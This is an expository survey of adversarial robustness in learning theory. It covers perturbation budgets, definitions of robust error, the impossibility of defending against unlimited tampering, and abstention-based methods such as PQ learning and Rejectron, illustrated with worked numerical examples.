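# Robust learning against adversarial examples: perturbation budgets and oracle access to the classifier

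## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the perturbation adversary

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or the name of an object for a photograph. Research on adversarial robustness studies how classifiers behave when someone deliberately alters the input. If a small alteration makes the classifier give a wrong label, the altered input is an adversarial example.

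The instance space, written X, is the set of all inputs a classifier can receive. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gives the example of a space of medical images, with label 1 for images that show a certain abnormality and label 0 for the rest. Some inputs are more common than others, so the theory assumes a data distribution D, a probability distribution over pairs (x, y) of an input and its true label. The error of a classifier h is the probability that h(x) differs from y on a new pair drawn from D. Practitioners estimate it by the test error, the share of mistakes on examples held back from training. The training error is the share of mistakes on the training examples.

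A classifier can have very low training and test error and still fail completely on slightly altered inputs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each and pixel values between 0 and 1. Its training error was 0% and its test error 1.64%. They then searched for small changes to the training images that reduced the network's accuracy on them to 0%. The average change per pixel (root mean square) was only 0.058. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, left accuracy at 100%. The effect therefore depends mostly on the direction of the change, and random testing almost never finds a harmful direction.

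The best-known image example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took GoogLeNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and shifted the pixel values of one photograph by 0.007, a step that corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, reproduces the result: the label changes from "panda" to "gibbon", and a viewer notices no difference. To find the change, Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the training cost with respect to the image, which gives for each pixel the direction that makes the network's answer worse. They moved every pixel by the same amount ε in that direction:

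z = x + ε · sign(gradient of the cost at x)

They explain that this works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with every weight either +0.1 or −0.1. An adversary that moves each pixel by 0.05 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 3.92. If it moves each pixel up or down at random instead, most of the shifts cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.14. The gap widens as the number of pixels grows.

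### Learning from random examples

Robust learning theory borrows most of its vocabulary from standard learning theory, which has no adversary. The central notion of the standard theory is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) gives the usual definition. A class H of candidate classifiers is PAC learnable if there is a learning rule such that, for every error level ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size m for which the rule, given m random examples, returns a classifier with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same m must work for every data distribution on which some member of H makes no errors. Agnostic PAC learning drops the assumption of a perfect member and requires only that the returned classifier's error be within ε of the error of the best classifier in H.

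A simple example shows how such a guarantee arises. Suppose inputs are numbers, and the true label is 1 at or above an unknown cut t and 0 below it. The learner receives m random examples and places its own cut at the smallest example labelled 1, so it errs only on inputs between t and that cut. For the error to exceed 5%, all m examples must have missed the stretch just above t that holds 5% of the probability. The probability of this is at most 0.95^m, which is about 4.8% for m = 59. So 59 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, wherever t lies.

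With real data, often no classifier in H labels every training example correctly. The usual rule is then empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses a classifier in H with the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Let the training inputs be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, with labels 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. Any cut between 0.4 and 0.7 gets one of the five wrong, a training error of 20%, and no other cut does as well. ERM may return any of these cuts, although some are more vulnerable to an adversary than others. If the adversary adds 0.02 to the input at 0.4, a cut at 0.41 mislabels it but a cut at 0.55 does not.

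The number of examples needed to learn a class depends on its capacity, which is usually measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling the set, some member of the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Cuts on a line, which label points 0 on the left and 1 on the right, have VC dimension 1, because a cut can give a single point either label but can't label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Intervals on a line, which label points 1 inside and 0 outside, have VC dimension 2, because no interval gives three points in a row the labels 1, 0, 1. The class of all functions on the line shatters every finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite. Some function in this class fits any sample perfectly, but the fit gives no information about the next input.

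A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and ERM then suffices. The best learning rules need a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, a classical bound that Hanneke and Shaeiri restate. These results assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, an assumption that fails when an adversary alters the inputs.

### The formal adversary

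*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple model of this adversary, used for a theorem about metrics chosen after training. There are two classes, 0 and 1. A fair coin picks the class b, and a sampler draws an input x of that class. The perturbation adversary A is an algorithm that receives x and returns a changed input z from the same input space X. Before returning z, A may submit inputs of its choice to the classifier C and read the resulting labels. This is called oracle access, and each submitted input with its answer is a query. Queries let A test candidate changes without seeing the classifier's internals.

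The adversary also needs a limit, since otherwise it could replace x with a genuine member of the other class. Döttling and colleagues set the limit with a metric, a distance Δ between inputs, and a budget r. The adversary has budget r if

Δ(x, A(x)) < r for every x in X.

Dividing all distances by r turns any budget into a budget of 1. A budget of 0.2 under Δ, for instance, is a budget of 1 under the metric 5Δ. The rescaling is harmless in proofs, but it also means that a budget on its own, without its metric, carries no information. All the inputs the adversary may put in place of x form the perturbation set U(x), which under a metric is a ball around x. (Most other work also admits points at distance exactly r. This changes nothing when single points have no probability of their own.)

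Success is measured against guessing, which is right half the time when a fair coin picks the class. The classifier's advantage is

Pr[C(x) = b] − 1/2,

and its advantage under attack is

Pr[C(A(x)) = b] − 1/2.

Both lie between −1/2 and 1/2. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. When they shifted each pixel by 0.25 with the gradient-sign method, the error rate rose to 99%. If 3s and 7s are equally common, the advantage falls from 0.484 to −0.49. A negative advantage means that the classifier does worse than a coin flip. The attack used the classifier's weights directly, so the adversary was white-box, meaning that it knew the classifier completely, and it needed no queries.

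Döttling and colleagues define two strengths of robustness. A strongly robust classifier keeps its advantage even against an adversary that is given the true class b and the secret parameters from which the sampler generates the data. This adversary knows everything about the data but can learn about the classifier only through queries. Under weak robustness, the adversary must alter inputs of one class so that the classifier treats them like genuine inputs of the other, which is harder than merely disrupting its classification.

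The robust error of a classifier h is the probability, over a random pair (x, y), that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y. It counts an input as an error whenever a harmful change exists, whether or not any algorithm would find it. The error rate that a particular adversary achieves within the budget is therefore a lower bound on the robust error, and can be far below it if the adversary searches badly. For the logistic regression the two are equal, because on a linear classifier the gradient-sign change is the most damaging one possible within its limit.

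### From spam filters to image classifiers

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the subject to work on spam filtering in 2004, although many papers date it to 2014, when attacks on image networks drew wide attention. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described filtering as a game in which the spammer turns a message x into A(x) and incurs a cost for every feature changed. The spammer changes the message only if the total cost is below the gain from getting past the filter, so the gain acts as a budget set by the spammer's interests rather than by a rule. Their spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic and instead let the adversary query the filter, starting with one message that it blocks and one that it passes. The adversary tries to find the lowest-cost message that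 still passes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They point out that this differs from PAC learning because the adversary needs only one good input and doesn't have to reconstruct the whole classifier.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) made the distance limit explicit in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. Their adversary must stay within a maximum distance of the original sample, and they raised that maximum step by step to see how quickly detectors of malicious PDF files failed. They argued that the distance should reflect the effort of the manipulation, such as the number of words a spammer can change before the message loses its meaning. Also in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" for altered images. They looked for the smallest change that produces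 a chosen wrong label, rather than setting a maximum distance in advance. The model of Döttling and colleagues combines the distance limit of the evasion attacks with the queries of Lowd and Meek.

### An example on the unit interval

A worked example is easier to check when each input is a single number than when it is a photograph, because nobody can write down the distribution of photographs. Let the inputs lie in [0, 1]. Class 0 has 60% of the probability, spread evenly over [0, 0.4], and class 1 has the other 40%, spread evenly over [0.6, 1], so no data fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The classifier has a threshold at 0.5 and assigns label 0 below it and label 1 at or above it. The distance between two inputs is their absolute difference. Without an adversary, the classifier makes no errors.

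With a budget of 0.05, the adversary can push the highest input of class 0 from 0.4 to 0.45 and the lowest input of class 1 from 0.6 to 0.55. Neither crosses the threshold, so the robust error is 0.

With a budget of 0.2, every input of class 0 above 0.3 can cross the threshold. These inputs fill a quarter of the class's range and hold 0.25 × 60% = 15% of the total probability. Every input of class 1 below 0.7 can cross as well, which adds 0.25 × 40% = 10%, so the robust error is 25%. For example, an input at 0.35 can move to 0.52 and get label 1. An ordinary test set would not reveal this error, because 0.52 lies in the gap, where no inputs occur under the data distribution.

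The same classifier on the same data thus has a robust error of 0 or of 25%, and a claim that it "is robust" is neither true nor false until further details are fixed. Biggio and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. For a perturbation adversary, these come down to four decisions that a claim has to state:

- The error definition, meaning which label counts as correct for the altered input. The 25% above compares the classifier's answer on z with the true label of the original x. A claim could compare it with the true label of z itself, and on some problems the result would be different.
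- The metric. Absolute difference is the obvious choice for single numbers. For images there are many candidates, and a change that is tiny under one can be large under another: a shift of the whole picture by one pixel is hard to see but alters a great many pixel values.
- The budget, in the units of that metric.
- The adversary's access, which ranges from complete knowledge of the classifier to a limited number of queries that return only a label. On the interval, an adversary that knows the threshold can compute the required move at once. One that does not know it must spend queries to find out where the label changes. The robust error is 25% in both cases, because it counts every harmful change that exists, but an adversary with few queries may achieve less.

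## Why unrestricted tampering defeats every useful classifier

Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on each of two classes, and the perturbation adversary may replace an input with any other member of the instance space. The adversary collects genuine inputs from both classes in advance, then replaces each input it receives with a collected one from the other class. The classifier labels 99% of the replacements correctly, so its answer matches the class of the original only 1% of the time. If the classes are equally common, its advantage over guessing falls from 0.49 to −0.49. The adversary must recognise the class of each input it receives, as spammers do with their own messages, but it makes no queries and needs to know only that the classifier is accurate.

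An adversary who can tamper without limit can replace an input with one from the other class. As Döttling and colleagues point out, any good classifier must assign the replacement to its new class, so its accuracy causes it to fail. A classifier with accuracy a on both classes has accuracy of only 1 − a under this swap, measured against the original labels.

Inverting every answer doesn't help the defender. The inverted classifier is 99% accurate against an adversary that swaps inputs between the classes, but the adversary moves after the defender has fixed the classifier, so it can leave the inputs alone and reduce accuracy to 1%. Even an adversary that can't tell the classes apart can make the classifier no better than guessing by replacing every input with the same input z. The classifier then always gives the same answer, which is right half the time.

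One objection to this argument is that tampering can change the correct label. If a spammer replaces an advertisement with a genuine business letter, the filter is right to let the letter through, and nobody reads the advertisement. Whether the swap counts as an error depends on which label the classifier should have given to the altered input.

### Three notions of error

Let c(x) be the true label of x, and suppose x is changed to z. The classifier's answer h(z) can be compared with the true label of the original input, c(x), the true label of the altered input, c(z), or the classifier's earlier answer, h(x). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found all three comparisons in the literature, often without a clear statement of which was used. The names used below for the first two come from Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness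 of Robust Classification*.

- Constant-in-the-ball error is another name for the robust error, the probability that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x). It suits cases where z is a corrupted copy of x and the classifier should recover the label of the original. A malicious program that its author has disguised is still malicious. To evaluate the error on an example, a tester needs only the label of x and the classifier.
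- Exact-in-the-ball error is the probability that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z). It suits cases where z is an input in its own right and may have a different true label. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, gives the example of a handwritten 3 that someone could easily turn into an 8. The tester now needs true labels for inputs outside the data set.
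- Prediction-change error is the probability that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x). It measures only the stability of the answer and requires no true labels at all.

If no permitted change alters the true label, then c(z) = c(x) and the first two errors are equal. If the classifier is also correct on every unaltered input, all three errors are equal. Much work on images relies on these assumptions, because an image of a dog should still show a dog after a change too small to see.

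Without the assumptions, robust error and exact-in-the-ball error can differ widely. In the earlier example on the unit interval, a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 had a robust error of 25% at a budget of 0.2. If the true label also changes at 0.5, the classifier is correct everywhere, so its exact-in-the-ball error is 0. An input that moves from 0.35 to 0.52 now belongs to class 1, and the classifier labels it as class 1.

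Both Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact-in-the-ball definition because they think a perfect classifier should have no error. Their strongest example is parity functions, which label a string of bits by whether the number of 1s among certain chosen bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of the chosen bits changes the true label, so the true function itself has a constant-in-the-ball error of 100% at a budget of one bit. By the same measure, a classifier that always answers 0 has an error of only 50% when all strings are equally likely. The constant-in-the-ball definition, which most learning theorems use, has mostly practical advantages. It can be evaluated on ordinary labelled data, and it still makes sense when the same input can occur with different labels.

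### The unlimited adversary under each definition

An adversary without a budget has U(x) = X for every x, so it can reach inputs of every class. The assumption that changes preserve the true label therefore fails. The interval example, where the true label again changes at 0.5, shows how much the definitions differ when class 0 has 60% of the probability and class 1 has 40%.

| Classifier | Error without an adversary | Constant-in-the-ball | Prediction-change | Exact-in-the-ball |
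|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Threshold at 0.52 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always 0 | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Always 1 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

An adversary who can replace any input with any other can make every non-constant classifier h wrong every time. Such a classifier has inputs p and q with h(p) = 0 and h(q) = 1, so the adversary replaces every input of class 1 with p and every input of class 0 with q. Tampering can't change the output of a constant classifier, which errs only on the class it never predicts. The lowest achievable error is therefore the share of the rarer class, 40% in this example, and always predicting the more common class achieves it.

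The proof also explains why the swap at the start left 1% of the answers correct. That adversary took replacements from the stock without checking how the classifier labeled them. An adversary that can query the classifier can test a few replacements, keep one labeled 0 and one labeled 1, and use these two for all later inputs, which reduces accuracy to zero.

The same p and q work under prediction-change error. Whatever label h gives x, it gives the other label to either p or q, so the adversary can always change the prediction by replacing x with that point. Every non-constant classifier therefore has error 100%. Constant classifiers have error 0, but they're useless.

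Exact-in-the-ball error, by contrast, is 100% if there is even one input p with h(p) ≠ c(p), because the adversary can change every input to p. If there is no such input, the error is 0. The probability of p under the data distribution makes no difference. For example, the threshold at 0.52 mislabels only inputs from 0.5 up to 0.52, where no data fall, but its error is still 100%.

An unlimited adversary defeats useful classifiers in two ways, depending on the definition of robustness. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the task is ill-posed because even a classifier that labels every point correctly fails. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, the task has a solution, but as Gourdeau notes, the learner must find the true function exactly.

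A learner generally cannot find the true cut exactly from a finite sample. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, the learner that places its cut at the smallest training example with label 1 almost surely places it slightly above the true one, whether it sees 59 examples or 59 million. The adversary only needs to move an input between the two cuts, where the classifier is wrong.

In practice, an adversary can find an error with little effort. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of genuine inputs, an adversary that submits 300 random ones with known labels has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and can then submit that input indefinitely. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) imitated such an adversary in an experiment on handwritten letters by filling the test set with copies of inputs that the classifier had got wrong. They conclude that high error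 is unavoidable if the classifier must answer every time, so they allow it to abstain on some inputs.

On some problems, a small budget does as much damage as an unlimited one. Suppose the true label is 1 exactly when bits 1, 2 and 3 are all 1, but the classifier checks bits 1, 2 and 4. On uniformly random strings they disagree 12.5% of the time. From any string, the adversary can set bits 1 and 2 to 1 and then, if bits 3 and 4 are equal, flip one of them. This takes at most three changes and always produces an error, however long the string is. Diochnos and colleagues prove more generally that, for rules of this kind, unless the classifier matches the true rule, its exact-in-the-ball error is 100% once the budget exceeds the number of bits in the shorter of the two rules.

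Gourdeau and colleagues go further and show that a budget of a single bit can defeat any learner. Suppose the true label is either the first bit or the second, and that in the data these two bits always agree. Both candidates then give every training example the same label, so no sample, however large, reveals which one is true. The adversary flips the first bit, which creates an input on which the candidates disagree. Whatever the classifier answers there is wrong under one of them. Its errors under the two candidates therefore add up to at least 100%, and under at least one of them its error is 50% or more. They extend the argument to every class of functions on bit strings except trivial ones, which have at most two members that differ on every input. For any other class, no learner succeeds on all distributions with a number of examples polynomial in the length of the string. (A learner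 that can also ask for the true labels of inputs of its choice is better off, and can identify a parity function exactly with as many questions as there are bits.)

### Theorems that hold for every perturbation set

Some results in learning theory appear to contradict this. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension under any perturbation map U, with about as many examples as ordinary learning needs. Their theorem does not limit the size of U(x), so it covers U(x) = X.

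The explanation lies in what the theorem guarantees. It uses constant-in-the-ball error and has the form

robust error of the learned classifier ≤ R\* + excess,

where R\* is the lowest robust error of any classifier in the class H, and the excess shrinks as the number of examples grows. The learner only has to come close to R\*, whatever R\* is. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, had already defined robust learnability by the same comparison.

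With an unlimited adversary, a classifier can meet this benchmark without any learning. Let H consist of thresholds on the interval example. If H includes thresholds above 1, it contains the classifier that always answers 0, and R\* is 40%. With an excess of one percentage point, the theorem guarantees a robust error of at most 41%, which always answering 0 already achieves. If H contains only thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, none of them is constant, so R\* is 100% and every classifier meets the guarantee.

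*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) also allows any non-empty U(x). Its main theorem assumes that classifiers in H can bring the robust error down to 0 or arbitrarily close to it, so R\* doesn't appear in the bound. With an unlimited adversary and two classes that both occur, the lowest possible robust error is the share of the rarer class, so the assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply. These results limit how many extra examples robustness requires, but not the loss of accuracy, which is part of R\*.

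The one-bit result of Gourdeau and colleagues is compatible with these theorems for a similar reason. It concerns the class of classifiers that each copy one bit of the input. Under exact-in-the-ball error, no learner can robustly learn this class against one-bit changes on every distribution. The class is robustly learnable under constant-in-the-ball error, but only because flipping the copied bit always changes the answer. Every classifier in the class therefore has a robust error of 100%, which any learner trivially matches or beats.

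### Claims that omit the budget or mix the definitions

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observe that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. "Our classifier is robust to adversarial examples" has both problems. Read literally, it is refuted by swapping one input for another. If its defenders reply that a swap is too large a change to count, they can say the same about any other counterexample, since they never said how large a change may be. Words such as "small" or "imperceptible" don't fix this without a metric and a number. A claim that holds "for every perturbation set" is different, and a reader should check how large its benchmark is for the perturbation set of interest.

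The unlimited adversary also provides a check on reported accuracy. Under constant-in-the-ball error, no classifier's accuracy against this adversary can exceed the share of the most common class, which is 60% on the interval and 10% for ten equally common classes. If a test with unlimited changes reports 80% on either problem, the attack was too weak or the evaluation has a fault. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes this check for image classifiers. The check does not carry over directly to language models, according to the paper, because attacks on them often have no stated constraint and, in 2025, could still fail without considerable manual work.

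Mixed definitions are harder to spot. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count an altered input as adversarial only if the classifier was right on the original, while others count any change of answer. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of unaltered inputs and changes its answer within the budget on 5%. A paper might call it "95% robust" because its prediction-change error is 5%. But Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, point out that an input adds to the robust error if the classifier either mislabels it or changes its answer within the budget. This classifier's robust error is therefore between 10% and 15%, depending on how many inputs fall into both groups.

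When a paper gives a formula but no name, a reader can identify the definition by setting U(x) = X and testing a constant classifier and the true labelling function on a problem where both classes occur. If the constant classifier gets a perfect score, the formula measures prediction change. If the true labelling function gets a perfect score, it measures exact-in-the-ball error. Neither classifier gets a perfect score under constant-in-the-ball error.

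## Letting the classifier abstain instead of limiting the adversary

An adversary that can change inputs without limit defeats every useful classifier that must label all inputs. A selective classifier may abstain instead, which in practice can mean passing the input to a person or using a cautious default. It consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs. It outputs h(x) if x is in S and rejects x otherwise. The idea goes back to work on character recognition in the 1950s, but researchers mostly studied it for test inputs from the same distribution as the training examples. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that it can also give guarantees when an adversary chooses the test inputs freely.

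### Why the learner needs to see the test inputs

The option to abstain is not enough by itself. If the learner fixes both h and S after training, the adversary can still find one error in S and repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the learner look at the test inputs, without their labels, before it chooses S. The learner can then treat a thousand near-copies of one input as suspicious, even if each looks normal on its own.

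Choosing S more cautiously can't replace seeing the test inputs, as an example with intervals on the line shows. Suppose the true label is 1 inside an unknown interval and 0 outside it, and all training examples happen to have label 0. The interval may lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. Without knowing where the test inputs fall, a learner has to reject every gap to be safe, which rules out practically all genuine inputs if the data distribution is continuous. If it sees the test inputs, it needs to reject only the gaps that contain many of them.

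PQ learning turns this into a definition. Training inputs come from a distribution P and test inputs from a distribution Q, which may be anything. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, and the same rule f, from a known class, determines the true labels in both. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return h and S such that

Pr[x not in S, for x from P] + Pr[x in S and h(x) ≠ f(x), for x from Q] ≤ ε.

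The first term is the rejection rate on genuine inputs, and the second is the error rate on test inputs. The definition doesn't limit rejections under Q, because the classifier should reject most test inputs if they look nothing like the training inputs.

### Rejectron on an interval

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows when some classifier in the class fits the training data perfectly:

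1. Fit h to the labelled examples by ERM.
2. Among the classifiers that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected. Call it c.
3. If c and h disagree on at most a share ε of the test set, stop. Otherwise reject every input on which they disagree, and go back to step 2.

For example, suppose the training inputs 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 have label 0, and 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6 have label 1. Suppose also that ε is 0.15 and that ERM returns h, the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, while the true interval runs from 0.28 to 0.65. The test set has four genuine inputs (0.12, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.85) and six from the adversary (0.7 and five copies of 0.3). h mislabels only the copies of 0.3.

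The interval from 0.25 to 0.75 also fits all the training examples, and it disagrees with h on six of the ten test inputs. Rejectron therefore rejects everything from 0.25 to 0.75 except the inputs from 0.4 to 0.6. All intervals that fit the training examples agree on the four remaining test inputs, so the algorithm stops, with no errors. It rejected 0.7 unnecessarily, since h labels it correctly.

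If all ten training labels are 0, h can be the classifier that always answers 0. An interval around 0.3 fits the training data and disagrees with h on five test inputs, so Rejectron rejects the inputs in that interval. Every other gap between training points contains at most one test input, or 10% of the test set, so the algorithm stops. The true interval lies within a single gap, so h makes at most one error on the inputs that remain.

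The general proof is similar. The true rule f fits the training data, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, f would disagree with h on all of them, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron rejects few genuine test inputs because they come from the same distribution as the training inputs, which it never rejects. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test set, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and the rejection rate on genuine inputs is at most about d/(nε), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. A smaller ε gives fewer errors but more rejections, and the two balance when ε is about √(d/n).

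In full, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the test set and the rejection rate on genuine inputs are both at most

√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

This holds for every test set, including one from a white-box adversary that knows P, f, h and the algorithm. For intervals (d = 2) and δ = 5%, the bound is 7.6% with 10,000 training examples and 0.9% with a million. Ordinary learning has an error of order d/n, or about 0.6% with 10,000 examples if the constants were the same.

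No algorithm can close this gap in general. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every d there is a class of VC dimension d on which any learner's expected errors and rejections add up to at least a constant times √(d/n). More unlabelled test inputs don't lower this bound. When the adversary picks the test set directly, n in the bound becomes the number of training or test inputs, whichever is smaller.

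The rejection rate on the test inputs has a limit of its own:

rejection rate under Q ≤ rejection rate under P + total variation distance between P and Q.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the smallest share of inputs one must change to turn a sample from P into one from Q. If the classifier rejects 1% of genuine inputs and the adversary replaces 30% of the test inputs, the classifier rejects at most 31% of all test inputs. If the adversary replaces every test input, this limit exceeds 100% and is useless.

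### The experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried the idea on eight lower-case letters, with 7,000 training images of each. They built two test sets of 48,000 images each, half of them genuine. For the other half of the first set, the adversarial one, they took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing a single pixel in each copy by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. The other half of the second set was capital letters, which did not occur in training.

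For comparison, they trained SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain. It performed well on the capitals, with an error rate of 0.81% and a rejection rate of 45.89%. On the adversarial set, its error rate was 76.78% and its rejection rate was 24.04%, only slightly higher than the 21.08% for genuine images.

Their own method was a simplified, one-round version of Rejectron. They trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and rejected any input it confidently assigned to the test set. At a suitable threshold, both the error rate and the rejection rate on genuine images were low for both test sets. But the attack was easy for such a method to handle, because thousands of near-copies are simple to recognise and the adversary made no attempt to hide them from the second classifier.

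### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee assumes that the true labelling rule stays the same between training and testing. If a law changes what counts as an illegal image, old training labels may be wrong for new images, and Rejectron cannot detect this. The guarantee also requires some classifier in the class to fit the rule almost perfectly. If the best one can be wrong on up to a fraction η of inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%.

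Test inputs must arrive in batches, which suits a daily review of uploaded images better than a decision that can't wait. The classifier may also reject nearly everything an attacker sends, along with genuine inputs from people who are poorly represented in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning as a substitute for collecting representative data.

Computation is a further obstacle, because Rejectron calls ERM in every round and ERM is intractable for many simple classes. Learning only to accept or reject a test set as a whole is no easier if the training distribution is arbitrary. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows this by efficiently converting any such learner into a PQ learner. Even for linear classifiers, both tasks are at least as hard as learning logical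 formulas made of ORs of ANDs, a long-standing open problem in learning theory. A learner avoids this obstacle if it can query the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set, and the paper gives an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers in that case.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study inputs that arrive one at a time rather than in batches. In each of T rounds, the adversary either lets through a fresh input from the data distribution or injects one of its own. The learner predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the true label, but it never finds out whether the input was genuine. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, and so does every abstention on a genuine input, but abstentions on injected inputs don't count, however many there are.

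If the learner knows the data distribution, a simple strategy works for cuts on a line. The learner keeps track of the interval in which the true cut may still lie. A new input inside the interval divides it in two, and each possible label would rule out one part. The learner predicts the label that would keep the more probable part, so every mistake at least halves the probability of the interval. Once this probability is below 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, the learner abstains on all inputs inside the interval. Over a million rounds, it makes at most 20 mistakes, and the expected number of abstentions on genuine inputs is at most one. Without abstention, the adversary could keep submitting points from the interval and force mistakes indefinitely.

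Goel and colleagues proved an error bound of order d² log T for a general class of VC dimension d when the distribution is known. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrected inaccuracies in their proofs and extended the approach to noisy labels, though only for cuts on a line. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improved the bound to d log T.

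Learners rarely know the distribution, and not knowing it can greatly increase their error. For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues had an algorithm with an error of about √T over T rounds (√T is 1,000 when T is a million). In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) proved that for some of these classes, no learner can do better without knowing the distribution, apart from logarithmic factors.

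Their adversary divides the rounds into about √T blocks, each with its own distribution of inputs, and picks one at random to be genuine. In each block, one of about √T possible inputs has label 1, and the learner can't tell which one until it appears. An abstention falls in the genuine block with probability about 1/√T, and a prediction is wrong with probability of the same order. Over T rounds, either choice leads to an error of order √T.

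*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowing the distribution. Both its mistakes and its wrong abstentions grow roughly as T^(3/4), assuming the adversary fixes its injections in advance. For the same adversary, Blanchard and colleagues showed in November 2026 that, for any α from 0 up to but not including 1, a learner can limit its mistakes to order T^α and its wrong abstentions to order d·T^(1−α). No learner can improve on this trade-off for every class by more than a constant factor. The two bounds are equal at √(dT). Essentially the same rates hold if the learner doesn't see the true label after it abstains, which is more realistic where labels cost money. If the adversary can react to the learner's answers, comparable guarantees exist only for classes with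 additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

### An adversary with a limit on direction

In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) limit the directions in which the adversary can move an input but not the distance. Their adversary changes an image's features, the list of numbers that a neural network computes just before its last layer. A tiny change to the image can shift the features a long way, so they allow any distance and assume that the true label stays the same. The adversary can move the features to any point on a random line through them, or more generally in a random low-dimensional subspace.

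A classifier that can't abstain must label every point in the feature space. If the boundary between two classes is flat, almost every line crosses it. Bending the boundary around one class protects that class but exposes the other. Balcan and colleagues prove that however the classifier divides the space, for at least one class the adversary succeeds with a probability of nearly one half or more on almost every input.

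A classifier that can abstain may leave most of the input space unlabelled. One such classifier finds the training example nearest to the input, returns its label if the distance is below a threshold τ, and abstains otherwise. To cause an error, the line along which the adversary moves the input must pass within τ of a training example from another class. If τ is 1 and the only such example is at distance 10 from the input, a random line passes close enough with a probability of 6.4% in the plane but only 0.5% in three dimensions. The probability keeps falling exponentially with the number of dimensions, so with hundreds of features it is negligible even with many training examples, provided the classes are well separated.

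They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 512 features per image. A linear classifier had an error rate of 5.6% on unaltered images and 100% under attack. The nearest-neighbour rule with τ = 3 had an error rate of 2.8% under attack and abstained on 10.6% of unaltered images. These results required deleting training examples that lay within a distance of 3 of another class. Without the deletions, the rule never abstained on unaltered images, but its error rate under attack was 60.5%.

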